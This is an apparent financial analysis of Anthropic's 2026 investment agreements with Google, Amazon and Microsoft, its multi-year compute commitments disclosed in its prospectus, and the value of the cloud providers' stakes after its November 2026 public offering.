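Google promised Anthropic more money in 2026 than Amazon did. Most of Google's money depends on how much Anthropic sells, while Amazon's additional investment depends on how much computing capacity Amazon delivers. Microsoft promised far less than either and seems to have no financing facility with Anthropic.

### Google's $40 billion

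Google and Anthropic signed their agreement in March 2026, a month before newspapers reported it. As of March 31, Alphabet had committed to invest $10.0 billion in a private company and had conditionally committed to provide another $30.0 billion by 2030. Alphabet didn't name the company, but the two sums add up to the "up to $40 billion" in the April reports.

Google spent the first $10 billion on Series G-2 stock. By June 30, the conditional commitment in Alphabet's accounts had fallen to $20.0 billion, although Anthropic had drawn nothing. This makes it more likely that Google supplied the other $10 billion that cloud providers invested in the Series H.

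In July, Fortune gave different figures, with $13.3 billion already invested and up to $30 billion still to come. These fit Google's position just after it bought $10 billion of Series G-2 stock and before Series H. Subtracting that purchase leaves about $3.3 billion from earlier years. Adding a $10 billion Series H purchase raises the amount invested to $23.3 billion and lowers the amount still to come to $20 billion, so the total remains $43.3 billion.

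Google's existing stake is also simpler than Amazon's mix of preferred stock and convertible notes. Google held roughly 14% of Anthropic in straight equity, according to court documents cited in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026).

### Two valuations for one price

Press reports gave Anthropic's valuation as $350 billion for the spring purchases, while Nolan uses $380 billion for the Series G price at which Amazon valued its older holdings. These are February's pre-money and post-money valuations, so both correspond to the same share price. Zinner found in the S-1 that the two companies bought the same class of preferred stock, so there is little reason to think either got a better price.

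Google's $10 billion bought about 2.5% of Anthropic, which was worth $395 billion at the February price, counting the shares sold in February and the Series G-2 shares. Dividing by $350 billion gives 2.9%, which is too high because it leaves out those shares.

Google probably expected less of a bargain than the timing of the news suggests. It signed in March, only weeks after the February price was set. By the time the deal became public, other investors were offering more than twice that price.

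### What releases Google's money

The financial milestones in Alphabet's accounts are targets for Anthropic's revenue over the preceding twelve months. The operational milestones are presumably the conditions Zinner found in the S-1 under certain third-party compute agreements, which are contracts for computing capacity that involve companies other than Google.

A twelve-month total moves much more slowly than the run-rate figures Anthropic tends to announce. Its run-rate passed $47 billion in May, but its actual revenue for the first six months of the year was $16.3 billion. Anthropic could therefore be far from meeting a target that looks easy given its run-rate. It redacted the targets but says it has historically exceeded them. If so, it either chose not to draw Google's money before June 30 or had not met the other conditions.

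Google may care about third-party contracts because it guarantees some of them. Alphabet has promised to cover certain data-centre payments if other companies default, and its maximum exposure under these guarantees rose from $16.9 billion at the end of 2025 to $43.8 billion at the end of June. Alphabet does not name the data-centre operators or their customers, so a link to Anthropic is a guess. But if some of those data centres serve Anthropic, a failure there would cost Google money on both its guarantees and its Anthropic shares, and Google would want to know that the contracts were in good standing before it invested more.

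Google can also defer the funding that depends on revenue, but it isn't clear how strong this right is. Zinner's wording would allow Google to postpone a payment even after Anthropic meets every published condition, including the revenue target. Rijo, who read the contracts, writes that Google "can tie" $30 billion to revenue targets, which sounds more like a right to withhold money until Anthropic hits them. Under Rijo's wording, Google could still choose to pay if Anthropic missed its targets.

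### Google's cap and its option

Google's ownership is capped at 14.99%, compared with 12% for Amazon, and Google can waive its cap. As with Amazon, any money that can't convert into shares because of the cap stays in interest-free notes.

The cap matters much less to Google at present. Cape Fear Advisors report from the final prospectus that Google owned 1.77 billion of Anthropic's 13.2 billion shares after the public offering, or 13.4%. On that count, it could take about 243 million more shares before it reached 14.99%:

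(1.775 billion + 0.243 billion) ÷ (13.220 billion + 0.243 billion) ≈ 14.99%

At the $83 offering price, those shares would cost about $20 billion. Google had only $10 billion of its facility left by then, so the share price would have to fall below about $41 before any of that money became debt under the cap. If the cap uses a wider share count, as Amazon's seems to, the price could fall further before that happened. A draw on Google's facility would therefore most likely give Anthropic money it never has to repay, whereas a draw on Amazon's would mostly add to its notes.

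Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of Class N stock at the public offering price. The option was twice the size of Amazon's and reduced the facility in the same way. Google used the full option in November, so *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the remaining facility at $10 billion.

Google's option to buy at the market price guaranteed it a block of shares in an offering that many investors wanted to join, and let it invest without waiting for Anthropic to ask. Anthropic got cash without meeting the revenue targets, but gave up the same amount of later funding.

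It may also have made the last $10 billion harder to get. Under a comparable agreement between Anthropic and the chipmaker AMD, AMD's early share purchase counts against the first money that milestones would have released. If Google's agreement works the same way, Anthropic has to meet the later, presumably higher, targets before it can draw any of that $10 billion.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

In November 2025, Microsoft pledged to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, and Anthropic ordered $30 billion of Azure services. Nvidia said Anthropic would run on its infrastructure for the first time, so the deal also gave Nvidia a customer that had built much of its business on Amazon's and Google's chips.

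Neither Microsoft's pledge nor Nvidia's seems to resemble the Amazon and Google facilities. Nvidia told its shareholders that its agreement was "subject to certain closing conditions", which normally means conditions such as legal approvals. Rijo's list of the financing agreements that Anthropic filed with its S-1 includes contracts with AWS, Broadcom and Google, but none with Microsoft. Anthropic has published no delivery milestone, revenue target or ownership cap for Microsoft, though there could be private terms.

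Anthropic counted part of both pledges in its Series G in February 2026 without giving the amounts. Microsoft's later accounts allow an estimate of its part. For April to June, Microsoft (2026) reported a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment, and the obvious cause is the higher share price in Series H. Anthropic was worth $395 billion at the old price, counting the Series G-2 shares, and $900 billion just before the Series H money arrived. Each dollar of stock at the old price had therefore become about $2.28, a gain of $1.28:

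$3.2 billion ÷ 1.28 = $2.5 billion

So Microsoft probably held about $2.5 billion of stock at the Series G price, half its maximum pledge. Such a round fraction is some reason to believe the estimate, but the method assumes Microsoft revalued all its shares this way and ignores any other shares Anthropic issued in the spring. Leaving out the Series G-2 shares would lower the estimate to about $2.3 billion.

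The journalist Bort writes that Microsoft invested the full $5 billion in November 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's gain, which should have been about $6.4 billion if it had invested that much. The deal was announced as "up to" $5 billion, so she may have mistaken the maximum pledge for a payment.

Microsoft could have put the remaining $2.5 billion or so into Series H, but it probably didn't. If it had, Google would have needed to supply only $7.5 billion of the cloud providers' money, and its conditional commitment should have fallen to $22.5 billion, but Alphabet reported $20.0 billion. Microsoft bought another $1 billion of stock in November's private placement. If that counted towards the original pledge, about $1.5 billion of it remains.

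Nvidia's part of Series G is harder to estimate. Nvidia isn't a cloud provider as Anthropic uses the term, so any money it put into Series H would belong to the other $50 billion. Cape Fear Advisors connect Nvidia's 2025 pledge with the $10 billion it invested in the November placement, but note that the link is their own. If Nvidia had already paid some of the pledge in February, its total would exceed $10 billion, so at least part of the November purchase would have to be a new commitment.

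### The terms side by side

The table covers money each cloud provider has promised or invested since November 2025, and leaves out Amazon's older notes. Microsoft's amounts are estimates.

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock bought by June 30, 2026 | $5 billion Series G-2, $5 billion Series H | $10 billion Series G-2, very probably $10 billion Series H | About $2.5 billion, probably Series G |
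| Form of further money | Notes before the listing, common stock after it | Notes or stock | Stock |
| Condition for release | Amazon delivers computing capacity | Twelve-month revenue targets and conditions in third-party compute agreements | None published |
| Investor's control over timing | Option to invest up to $5 billion early in funding rounds | Option to buy up to $10 billion at the public offering, and a right to defer | None published |
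| Ownership cap | 12% | 14.99% | None published |
| Outstanding on June 30, 2026 | $15 billion | $20 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Outstanding after the public offering | $15 billion | $10 billion | About $1.5 billion, if the November purchase counts |
| End date | About May 2029 | December 2030 | None published |

### If revenue falls while capacity keeps arriving

Anthropic has not yet relied on either facility. Amazon and Google together paid Anthropic about $40 billion in 2026, including Google's purchase in November, apparently all for direct share purchases. The conditions will matter if Anthropic needs the remaining $25 billion.

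Suppose that demand for Claude grows quickly for a year and then drops, perhaps because a competitor releases a better model. Amazon continues to finish the data centres it started long before. In this hypothetical case, Google releases $5 billion when twelve-month revenue reaches $85 billion and another $5 billion when it reaches $100 billion. Amazon passes delivery milestones in the sixth and eighth quarters.

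| Quarter | Revenue in the quarter | Revenue over twelve months | Google money released | Amazon money released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $26 billion | $80 billion | None | None |
| 5 | $24 billion | $90 billion | $5 billion | None |
| 6 | $20 billion | $92 billion | None | $5 billion |
| 7 | $16 billion | $86 billion | None | None |
| 8 | $12 billion | $72 billion | None | $5 billion |

Anthropic reaches Google's first target after its sales have begun to fall, because a strong quarter has replaced a weak one in the twelve-month total. It never reaches the second target. By the eighth quarter, its revenue is less than half its peak, its bills are still rising as new capacity arrives, and the only new investment comes from Amazon.

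Anthropic would do well to draw Google's first $5 billion immediately. If it waited until the eighth quarter, its twelve-month revenue would be back below the target, and the money might no longer be available. Google could also use its right to defer. Anthropic therefore has a reason to take revenue-linked money while business is good, even if it doesn't need the money yet.

The revenue condition limits how much Google can lose if Anthropic fails. It also makes Google's obligations largest when Claude is selling well, possibly at the expense of Google's own Gemini models. Strong Claude sales would, however, raise the value of Google's existing stake in Anthropic. Amazon accepts more of the risk that demand will fall, but it controls the pace of delivery and earns cloud revenue from what it delivers.

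The two conditions also give Anthropic different incentives. Google's revenue targets ignore profit, so Anthropic could get Google's money sooner by cutting prices to win large customers, even if those customers cost more to serve than they paid. Amazon's milestones count only capacity that Amazon delivers, so they give Anthropic a reason to order from Amazon instead of another supplier, but not to chase sales.

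If the problem were late data centres rather than weak demand, Anthropic could still receive Google's money while Amazon's was withheld. Having both commitments therefore protects Anthropic better than a larger one from either company would. The protection is weakest when a capacity shortage limits sales, because a long delay at AWS could then hold up Amazon's next $5 billion and also leave Anthropic short of Google's revenue targets.

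## What must Anthropic buy from the cloud providers?

Under the April 2026 agreement with Amazon, Anthropic must spend more than $100 billion over ten years and gets up to 5 gigawatts of AWS capacity. The commitment covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, and Anthropic can buy later generations as they come out. Amazon also listed tens of millions of cores of Graviton, its general-purpose processor, and more capacity in Asia and Europe for answering users' requests.

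When Anthropic signed the agreement, it was already running Claude on Project Rainier, an AWS cluster of nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. It expected nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, but neither company gave a date for Trainium4 or for the full 5 gigawatts.

Neither appears to have published how much of the 5 gigawatts is running. If Amazon keeps to its schedule, a little under a fifth will be running at the end of 2026. Project Rainier probably doesn't count towards the 5 gigawatts, because the Series H announcement describes them as "new capacity".

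Anthropic will spend at least $100 billion, and Amazon has agreed to provide up to 5 gigawatts. Dividing the spending by the capacity gives $20 billion per gigawatt for the whole decade. This is probably too low, because Anthropic could easily spend more than its minimum if it took all 5 gigawatts.

### The minimums in the prospectus

Anthropic's S-1 gives a minimum commitment for each of the three cloud providers. The table's figures come from the November 2 amended version, and Sean calculated the yearly averages from them.

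| Provider | Minimum commitment | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | $34.2 billion |

Sean has the Microsoft contract ending in June 2033 rather than May, which hardly changes the average.

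The first public version of the S-1, filed on October 26, listed a lower minimum of $114.5 billion for Google and a total of $269.4 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the higher figure from the amendment a week later. Google and Anthropic kept amending their March agreement through October, so the extra $6.8 billion probably comes from a late change to the contract.

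Cape Fear Advisors found the same Google and Amazon minimums in the next amendment, dated November 10. Eight days later, Anthropic (2026) announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission had declared the company's registration effective. No later change to the minimums is known.

Google has the largest minimum purchase commitment, even though Anthropic calls AWS its primary cloud provider and training partner. Google's contract is also shorter than Amazon's, so its average minimum per year is 50% higher. Microsoft's minimum is about 50% more than the $30 billion of Azure capacity that Anthropic ordered in November 2025, so the companies have presumably enlarged the order since.

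### Paying for unused capacity

All three agreements require Anthropic to spend the minimum "regardless of actual usage", a phrase Zinner quotes from the S-1. The gas industry calls this kind of contract take-or-pay. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference as a shortfall payment, or "true-up".

Adjustments and exceptions can reduce the shortfall payment, but Zinner does not list them. Late delivery is probably one, because Anthropic can't use chips that the provider hasn't installed. Sean's account supports this, since the providers earn the money only as they deliver each block of capacity.

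Anthropic can end any of the three agreements if the provider commits a material breach and fails to fix it. A material breach is, roughly, a failure serious enough to deprive the other side of what it bargained for. A fall in demand for Claude, a cheaper offer from a competitor, or a better chip elsewhere would not qualify. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) describes the same terms in the November 10 amendment.

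Under the Microsoft contract, Anthropic can also cancel certain tranches of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This could soon matter, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Microsoft has not disclosed whether any of that capacity is for Anthropic.

These terms make Anthropic's orders unusually reliable revenue for the providers, as long as Anthropic can pay. Sean calculates that Amazon's $110.0 billion equals about 19% of AWS's backlog, the orders it has not yet delivered. Zinner points out that a right to payment does not ensure that the customer can pay. If Anthropic were close to failing, the providers might accept lower minimums to keep it as a customer, but Anthropic could not count on that.

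### A year in which Anthropic needs a third less

Suppose the minimums for some future year match the averages in the table above and all three providers have delivered the capacity on time, but Anthropic needs a third less than it committed to buy.

| Provider | Minimum for the year | Capacity Anthropic uses | Paid for unused capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $16.5 billion | $11.0 billion | $5.5 billion |
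| Amazon | $11.0 billion | $7.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Microsoft | $6.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Total | $34.2 billion | $22.8 billion | $11.4 billion |

Anthropic's bill stays at $34.2 billion, so each unit of computing it uses costs 50% more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute. If revenue also fell by a third and all its compute came on these terms, that share would rise to 87%, leaving 13% for salaries and everything else.

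The example assumes that the providers bill Anthropic for shortfalls every year. Neither Zinner nor Sean reports how often they do so, and the published minimums cover each contract's whole term. If the providers added up spending only at the end of the term, Anthropic could make up for a weak year by buying more in a strong one, and would owe a shortfall payment only if demand stayed low.

Anthropic would also have more protection if it had planned to buy more than the minimum. If it had planned to spend about $51 billion at the three providers, a one-third cut would leave its spending at roughly $34 billion, and it would owe no shortfall payment. The risk therefore depends on how far Anthropic's spending exceeds the minimums, which it has not published.

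Anthropic will probably pay less than the average early in each contract and more later, because providers need years to build the capacity. A fall in demand around 2030 could therefore cost it more than the same fall in 2027.

### Capacity from SpaceXAI

Anthropic rents Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX, under a much more flexible arrangement. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on it, under agreements that run into 2029. It expected SpaceXAI to finish delivering the capacity in December 2026 and the bill to be about $3.1 billion a month after that.

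At that rate Anthropic pays about $37 billion a year, more than the combined yearly average of all three cloud providers' minimums. But the initial periods, in which neither company can cancel, end in January and March 2027. After each period ends, either company can cancel that agreement on 90 days' written notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe very roughly $15 billion to $22 billion from December 2026 onwards, depending on how much of the capacity falls under each agreement.

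Anthropic could therefore respond to weak demand by leaving SpaceXAI and moving that work to the providers it has to pay anyway. Suppose it needs about $71 billion of capacity a year, with $34 billion from the three cloud providers and $37 billion from SpaceXAI. If its needs fall by a third, to about $48 billion, it can still use all the capacity it must buy from the cloud providers and get the other $14 billion or so from SpaceXAI. It would avoid a shortfall payment if it could reduce the SpaceXAI arrangement to about that amount.

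This plan requires Claude to run well on different chips. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work across Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so the company can probably move much of its work between them. Some tasks may run less efficiently after a move, and a large training run would be awkward to interrupt.

SpaceXAI can also give 90 days' notice. If it gave notice while demand for Claude was high, Anthropic would have about three months to replace capacity worth up to $37 billion a year. The cloud providers' contracts take away much of Anthropic's freedom to leave, but the providers can't withdraw their capacity as easily.

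### TPUs for 2028 to 2031

Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from several providers, including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates that it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion. The amount depends on how much capacity the providers deliver, how they deploy it, what it costs and whether they meet certain deployment conditions.

These purchases come on top of Google's $121.3 billion minimum. Anthropic leaves them out of its table of contractual obligations, presumably because the amount is too uncertain. They are not a fixed debt, but they are too large to ignore, since even the low estimate is larger than any of the three minimums.

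Before the S-1, a press report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years. Zinner could not determine whether that figure covered the same agreements. It differs from both the $121.3 billion minimum and the total including the later TPUs, which is about $246 billion to $271 billion.

### Why the totals differ

Press reports on the S-1 gave totals from about $390 billion to more than $900 billion, mostly because reporters counted different things. Part of the difference also came from new information. Anthropic left the total of its obligations blank in the October filing, then gave $895.4 billion in the November 2 amendment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the slightly higher total from November 10.

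| Total | Reported by | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9 billion | Kahn | The October minimums for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, plus the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn | The same four suppliers, plus other cloud deals, including Nscale and Lambda |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of agreements starting in 2026 and 2027, plus the TPUs for 2028 to 2031 |
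| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases and agreements to lease chips |
| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz | An estimate of all compute commitments from the October filing |
| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes | All purchase commitments and leases, most of them for compute and its infrastructure |

The $417 billion is more likely the total of many agreements, with December 31, 2025 as an accounting date. Forlini dates it to a single deal on that day, which can't be right if the sum includes the agreements with Amazon and SpaceXAI, because Anthropic signed those in 2026. Without them, it is hard to see what would make up most of the $417 billion.

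Kahn's $750 billion is almost exactly what one gets by adding three other figures:

$475 billion (cloud purchases) + $150 billion (high estimate for TPUs) + $125.2 billion (leases for Anthropic Direct) = $750.2 billion

Anthropic Direct is a plan to set up data centres that outside partners run for Anthropic, partly to depend less on suppliers that are also its competitors. The $125.2 billion is rent over five years, before interest. Kahn doesn't show this addition, but the match is close enough that it is probably the explanation.

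The estimate of about $800 billion is harder to reconstruct. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by June 30 but that had not yet started. Adding these to Kahn's $475 billion gives $796 billion. But the sum may count some capacity twice, because accounting rules can treat part of a cloud contract as a lease.

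The $900.9 billion total excludes the TPUs for 2028 to 2031. Including them would raise it to about $1.03 trillion to $1.05 trillion, spread over almost two decades. Minimum purchase commitments to the three cloud providers make up about 31% of the $900.9 billion.

None of these totals shows how much Anthropic would have to pay if it needed far less compute than it expects. AIStockWire comes closer. It counts Anthropic's contracts at their full value, $671.5 billion, and marks $441.7 billion of that as non-cancellable, including the three minimums, and another $218 billion as partly cancellable. On that count, Anthropic's firm obligations are well above $276.2 billion but well below the largest totals.

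### Revenue and the compute bill

Anthropic's compute costs have grown quickly, but until mid-2026 its revenue grew faster. In the first half of 2025, it spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure. Zinner reports that it spent 55% of its revenue on them in the first half of 2026. Revenue in that period was $16.3 billion, so it spent about $9.0 billion.

Kahn's two cost figures for the same six months add up to $12.1 billion, or 74% of revenue. If the 55% figure is right, they can't both consist only of compute costs. The $9.7 billion for research and future models probably includes other spending, such as salaries.

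The quarterly figures for 2026 show that the share stopped falling over the summer. The January to March figures are the half-year figures minus those for the second quarter.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | About 71% |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

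Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. In the explanation Rijo quotes, Anthropic attributes the change mainly to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations and $5.0 billion of compute bought under short-term commitments. It said such compute costs "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

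The short-term purchases made up about half of the quarter's compute bill, which is good evidence that ordering too little is also expensive. A company that avoids minimum commitments does not pay for idle chips, but it pays more for the chips it uses and may not find enough of them.

At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that buying too little capacity could drive customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expected. If it still does, it should be able to meet its commitments in about nine out of ten of the scenarios it considers. But Amodei said this before Anthropic signed the 2026 contracts with Google, Amazon and SpaceXAI, and nobody outside the company can check the forecast.

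The commitments are large even for a company growing this fast. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $33 billion, slightly less than the $34 billion average of the three minimums. By the third quarter, it was about $68 billion, so the same average would equal about half of revenue.

Anthropic must pay its suppliers a total of $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. This is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and about four times the rate of compute spending in the first half. Anthropic can cover it from savings if necessary. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its public offering raised about $79 billion more before fees.

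Savings will not be enough for the years after that. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first twelve months leaves about $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. To keep this spending at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to take in about $200 billion a year, three times its pace in the third quarter. This estimate is rough because a lease payment and the cost that appears in the accounts can fall in different years, and it leaves out the later TPUs.

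### Customers who can leave

Most of Anthropic's customers have not made commitments to it like those it made to its suppliers. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay based on usage, and many customers can leave at short notice.

Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June. The minimum it must buy from the three cloud providers is about 26 times as large. The $10.8 billion would cover less than two months of what Anthropic must pay all its suppliers in the year from October.

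So far, customers have mostly used their freedom to buy more. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% in September, which means customers from a year earlier were spending roughly nine times as much, including those who had left or cut back. This is strong evidence of demand, but many of those customers had only just begun using Claude heavily. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

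To narrow the gap, Anthropic offers business customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. These are much the same terms as Anthropic accepted from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The discounts reduce Anthropic's revenue per unit, but the contracts shift some of the risk of paying for unused capacity to its customers.

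## What are the stakes worth, and what happened to them when Anthropic went public?

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, above the $70 to $78 range it had given investors eight days earlier. It had also enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million. The banks underwriting the offering then used their option to buy another 147 million. According to Anthropic, this brought the total to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of those shares and kept the proceeds, so Anthropic received $91.6 billion. SpaceX's offering in June, which also included extra shares for the underwriters, raised $86.25 billion, according to AllMind.

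On the day the offering closed, Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of stock in a private placement to chosen buyers. After fees and payments to the selling shareholders, the two sales brought Anthropic about $117 billion, almost as much as the cash and short-term investments it already had.

### The $26 billion placement

Seven technology companies bought Class N stock, which carries no ordinary voting rights, at the same $83 per share the public paid. Cape Fear Advisors lists the amounts from the final prospectus.

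| Buyer | Amount | Shares | Main business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | Cloud capacity and TPUs |
| Nvidia | $10.0 billion | 120.5 million | GPUs |
| AMD | $2.5 billion | 30.1 million | GPUs |
| Broadcom | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Leases of AI chips |
| Micron | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Memory for AI chips |
| Microsoft | $1.0 billion | 12.0 million | Cloud capacity |
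| TSMC Partners | $0.5 billion | 6.0 million | Its parent, TSMC, manufactures AI chips |
| Total | $26.0 billion | 313.3 million | |

Amazon was not among them. Neither company seems to have given a reason, but Amazon's 12% ownership cap is a likely one. Amazon still held notes that it could not convert because of the cap, so any share it bought for $83 would have used up room under the cap for a share it could get by converting notes for about $3.37. It had also probably used its option to invest early when it bought Series H stock in May.

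The seven commitments were separate, so no buyer had to cover for another that failed to pay (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement*, 2026). Anthropic paid the underwriters about 56 cents a share on the public offering and nothing on the placement, which saved it roughly $176 million. The buyers received unregistered shares, which US securities rules generally prevent them from reselling to the public for some months. But they did not sign a lock-up, shareholders' usual agreement not to sell soon after a listing.

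The buyers had already promised much of the $26 billion. Zinner counts $12.5 billion of it, all of Google's and AMD's purchases, as earlier commitments turned into cash. Nvidia and Microsoft may also have been paying part of what they pledged in November 2025. If all of their purchases counted towards those pledges, only the $2.5 billion from Broadcom, Micron and TSMC would have been new.

### What Google's purchase left in its facility

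Google used its option in full to buy these shares, which reduced its financing facility by the same $10 billion. The facility has shrunk in two steps since March, the first of them very probably because of Series H:

$30 billion (original facility) − $10 billion (Series H) − $10 billion (public offering) = $10 billion

Google has now paid $30 billion of its $40 billion commitment, counting the Series G-2 stock, which was never part of the facility. The other $10 billion is still conditional.

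Amazon's facility is still $15 billion because Amazon bought nothing in November. If Anthropic sells shares to Amazon at the market price when it draws that money, a higher price means less dilution for Anthropic's other shareholders. At $83 a share, $15 billion buys about 181 million shares, and at $114 it buys about 132 million. The redacted pricing terms could change those numbers.

### Fixed dollars and fixed shares

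The seven buyers agreed to spend a fixed dollar amount before they knew the share price. Amazon's convertible notes give it a fixed number of shares, about 1.84 billion, as long as the stock trades above roughly $3.37. When the shares were priced at $83, above the $74 midpoint of the advertised range, the buyers got fewer shares and Amazon's claim became more valuable.

| | At $74 | At $83 |
|---|---|---|
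| Shares the seven buyers get for $26.0 billion | 351.4 million | 313.3 million |
| Value of the 1.84 billion shares due on Amazon's notes | $136.2 billion | $152.8 billion |

The seven buyers received 38 million fewer shares because of the higher price, but their shares were still worth $26.0 billion at the offering price. Amazon gained $16.6 billion without doing anything, though ever since it made the loans, it had carried the risk that the shares would never be worth more than it had lent.

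Since the offering, the seven buyers, like any other shareholder, have held a fixed number of shares whose value moves with the market. Only the undrawn commitments still have a fixed dollar amount.

The $152.8 billion overlaps with the value of Amazon's shares because it includes $24.3 billion for the notes that converted at the offering, which now count as part of Amazon's ordinary holding. The remaining notes account for the other $128.5 billion.

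### How 28% fits with the caps

In *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, or 28% together. Their agreements cap Amazon at 12% and Google at 14.99%, or 26.99% together, so the two companies seem to own more than they are allowed to.

Google is below its cap, and Amazon's cap probably counts more shares than those outstanding. Cape Fear Advisors' widest count is 18.14 billion shares, or 16.59 billion without those due on Amazon's own unconverted notes. Amazon's existing holding is 11.7% of the smaller figure, which is close enough to 12% to suggest that the cap uses a similar count, though probably not this exact one.

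The table applies several share counts to the same holdings of 1.936 billion shares for Amazon and 1.775 billion for Google. The last two rows also include the 1.548 billion shares due on Amazon's remaining notes.

| Shares counted | Total | Amazon | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering and placement | 13.22 billion | 14.6% | 13.4% | 28.1% |
| The same, plus the underwriters' extra shares | 13.37 billion | 14.5% | 13.3% | 27.8% |
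| Outstanding, without the Public Benefit Fund | 12.37 billion | 15.7% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| Outstanding, plus all of Amazon's notes | 14.77 billion | 23.6% | 12.0% | 35.6% |
| Fully diluted | 18.14 billion | 19.2% | 9.8% | 29.0% |

The first row uses the basic share count, as most reports do. That count became slightly out of date when the underwriters bought their extra shares, so the two companies held about 27.8% of the outstanding stock when the offering closed. The Public Benefit Fund holds 847 million shares that Anthropic contributed. These are legally outstanding, but accountants exclude them because a wholly owned Anthropic subsidiary holds them.

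In the fourth row, Amazon's stake without its cap is 23.6%. This assumes that all of Amazon's notes turn into shares, but employees' options and everyone else's rights to new shares do not. The fully diluted count includes all of these, so 19.2% is a better measure of Amazon's economic claim on Anthropic. Amazon cannot hold 19.2% in shares unless it waives the cap or the cap's limit rises far enough, but until then it keeps the value in notes.

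The day before trading began, the expected stakes were slightly larger. The figures in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) came from a preliminary filing that assumed a smaller offering and a lower price. Both stakes fell when Anthropic sold more shares. Google's fell further because its $10 billion bought about 15 million fewer shares at $83 than it would have at $74.

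The choice of share count matters just as much for the value of the whole company. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth $1.10 trillion on the basic count and $1.51 trillion fully diluted. Most headlines used the second figure. By early December, at $114 a share, the company was worth more than $1.5 trillion on the basic count. Two reports of a "$1.5 trillion" Anthropic can therefore be based on share prices more than a third apart.

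### What the stakes are worth

At $83 a share, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Lichtenberg estimates that the two companies had paid roughly $51 billion for these stakes, including Google's purchase in the placement, which leaves a paper gain of about $260 billion.

That estimate understates the gain because it subtracts everything Amazon has invested, including about $5 billion of principal in the remaining notes, but leaves out the shares due on those notes. Including those shares, Amazon's claim was worth $289 billion at the offering price, and the two companies' combined gain was about $385 billion.

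Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, 17% above the offering price, even as US stock indexes reached seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). They closed at $88.91 the next day and fell as low as $73.85 the following week. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reported a rise of nearly 16% on November 30.

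The latest available price is from the morning of December 4. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reported that the shares hit a new high of $124.17 and then fell to $114.44 within the first 17 minutes of trading. The second price was 5.45% below the previous day's close, so that close was about $121.

| Share price | Amazon's shares | Amazon's remaining notes | Google's shares |
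|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (late November low) | $143 billion | $114 billion | $131 billion |
| $83.00 (public offering) | $161 billion | $128 billion | $147 billion |
| $114.44 (December 4) | $222 billion | $177 billion | $203 billion |

Each $1 change in the share price changes the value of Amazon's total claim by about $3.5 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion. The fall from the high during the 17 minutes on December 4 reduced the value of Amazon's claim by about $34 billion.

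The $10 billion block of placement shares that Google bought was worth about $8.9 billion at the late November low and $13.8 billion on December 4.

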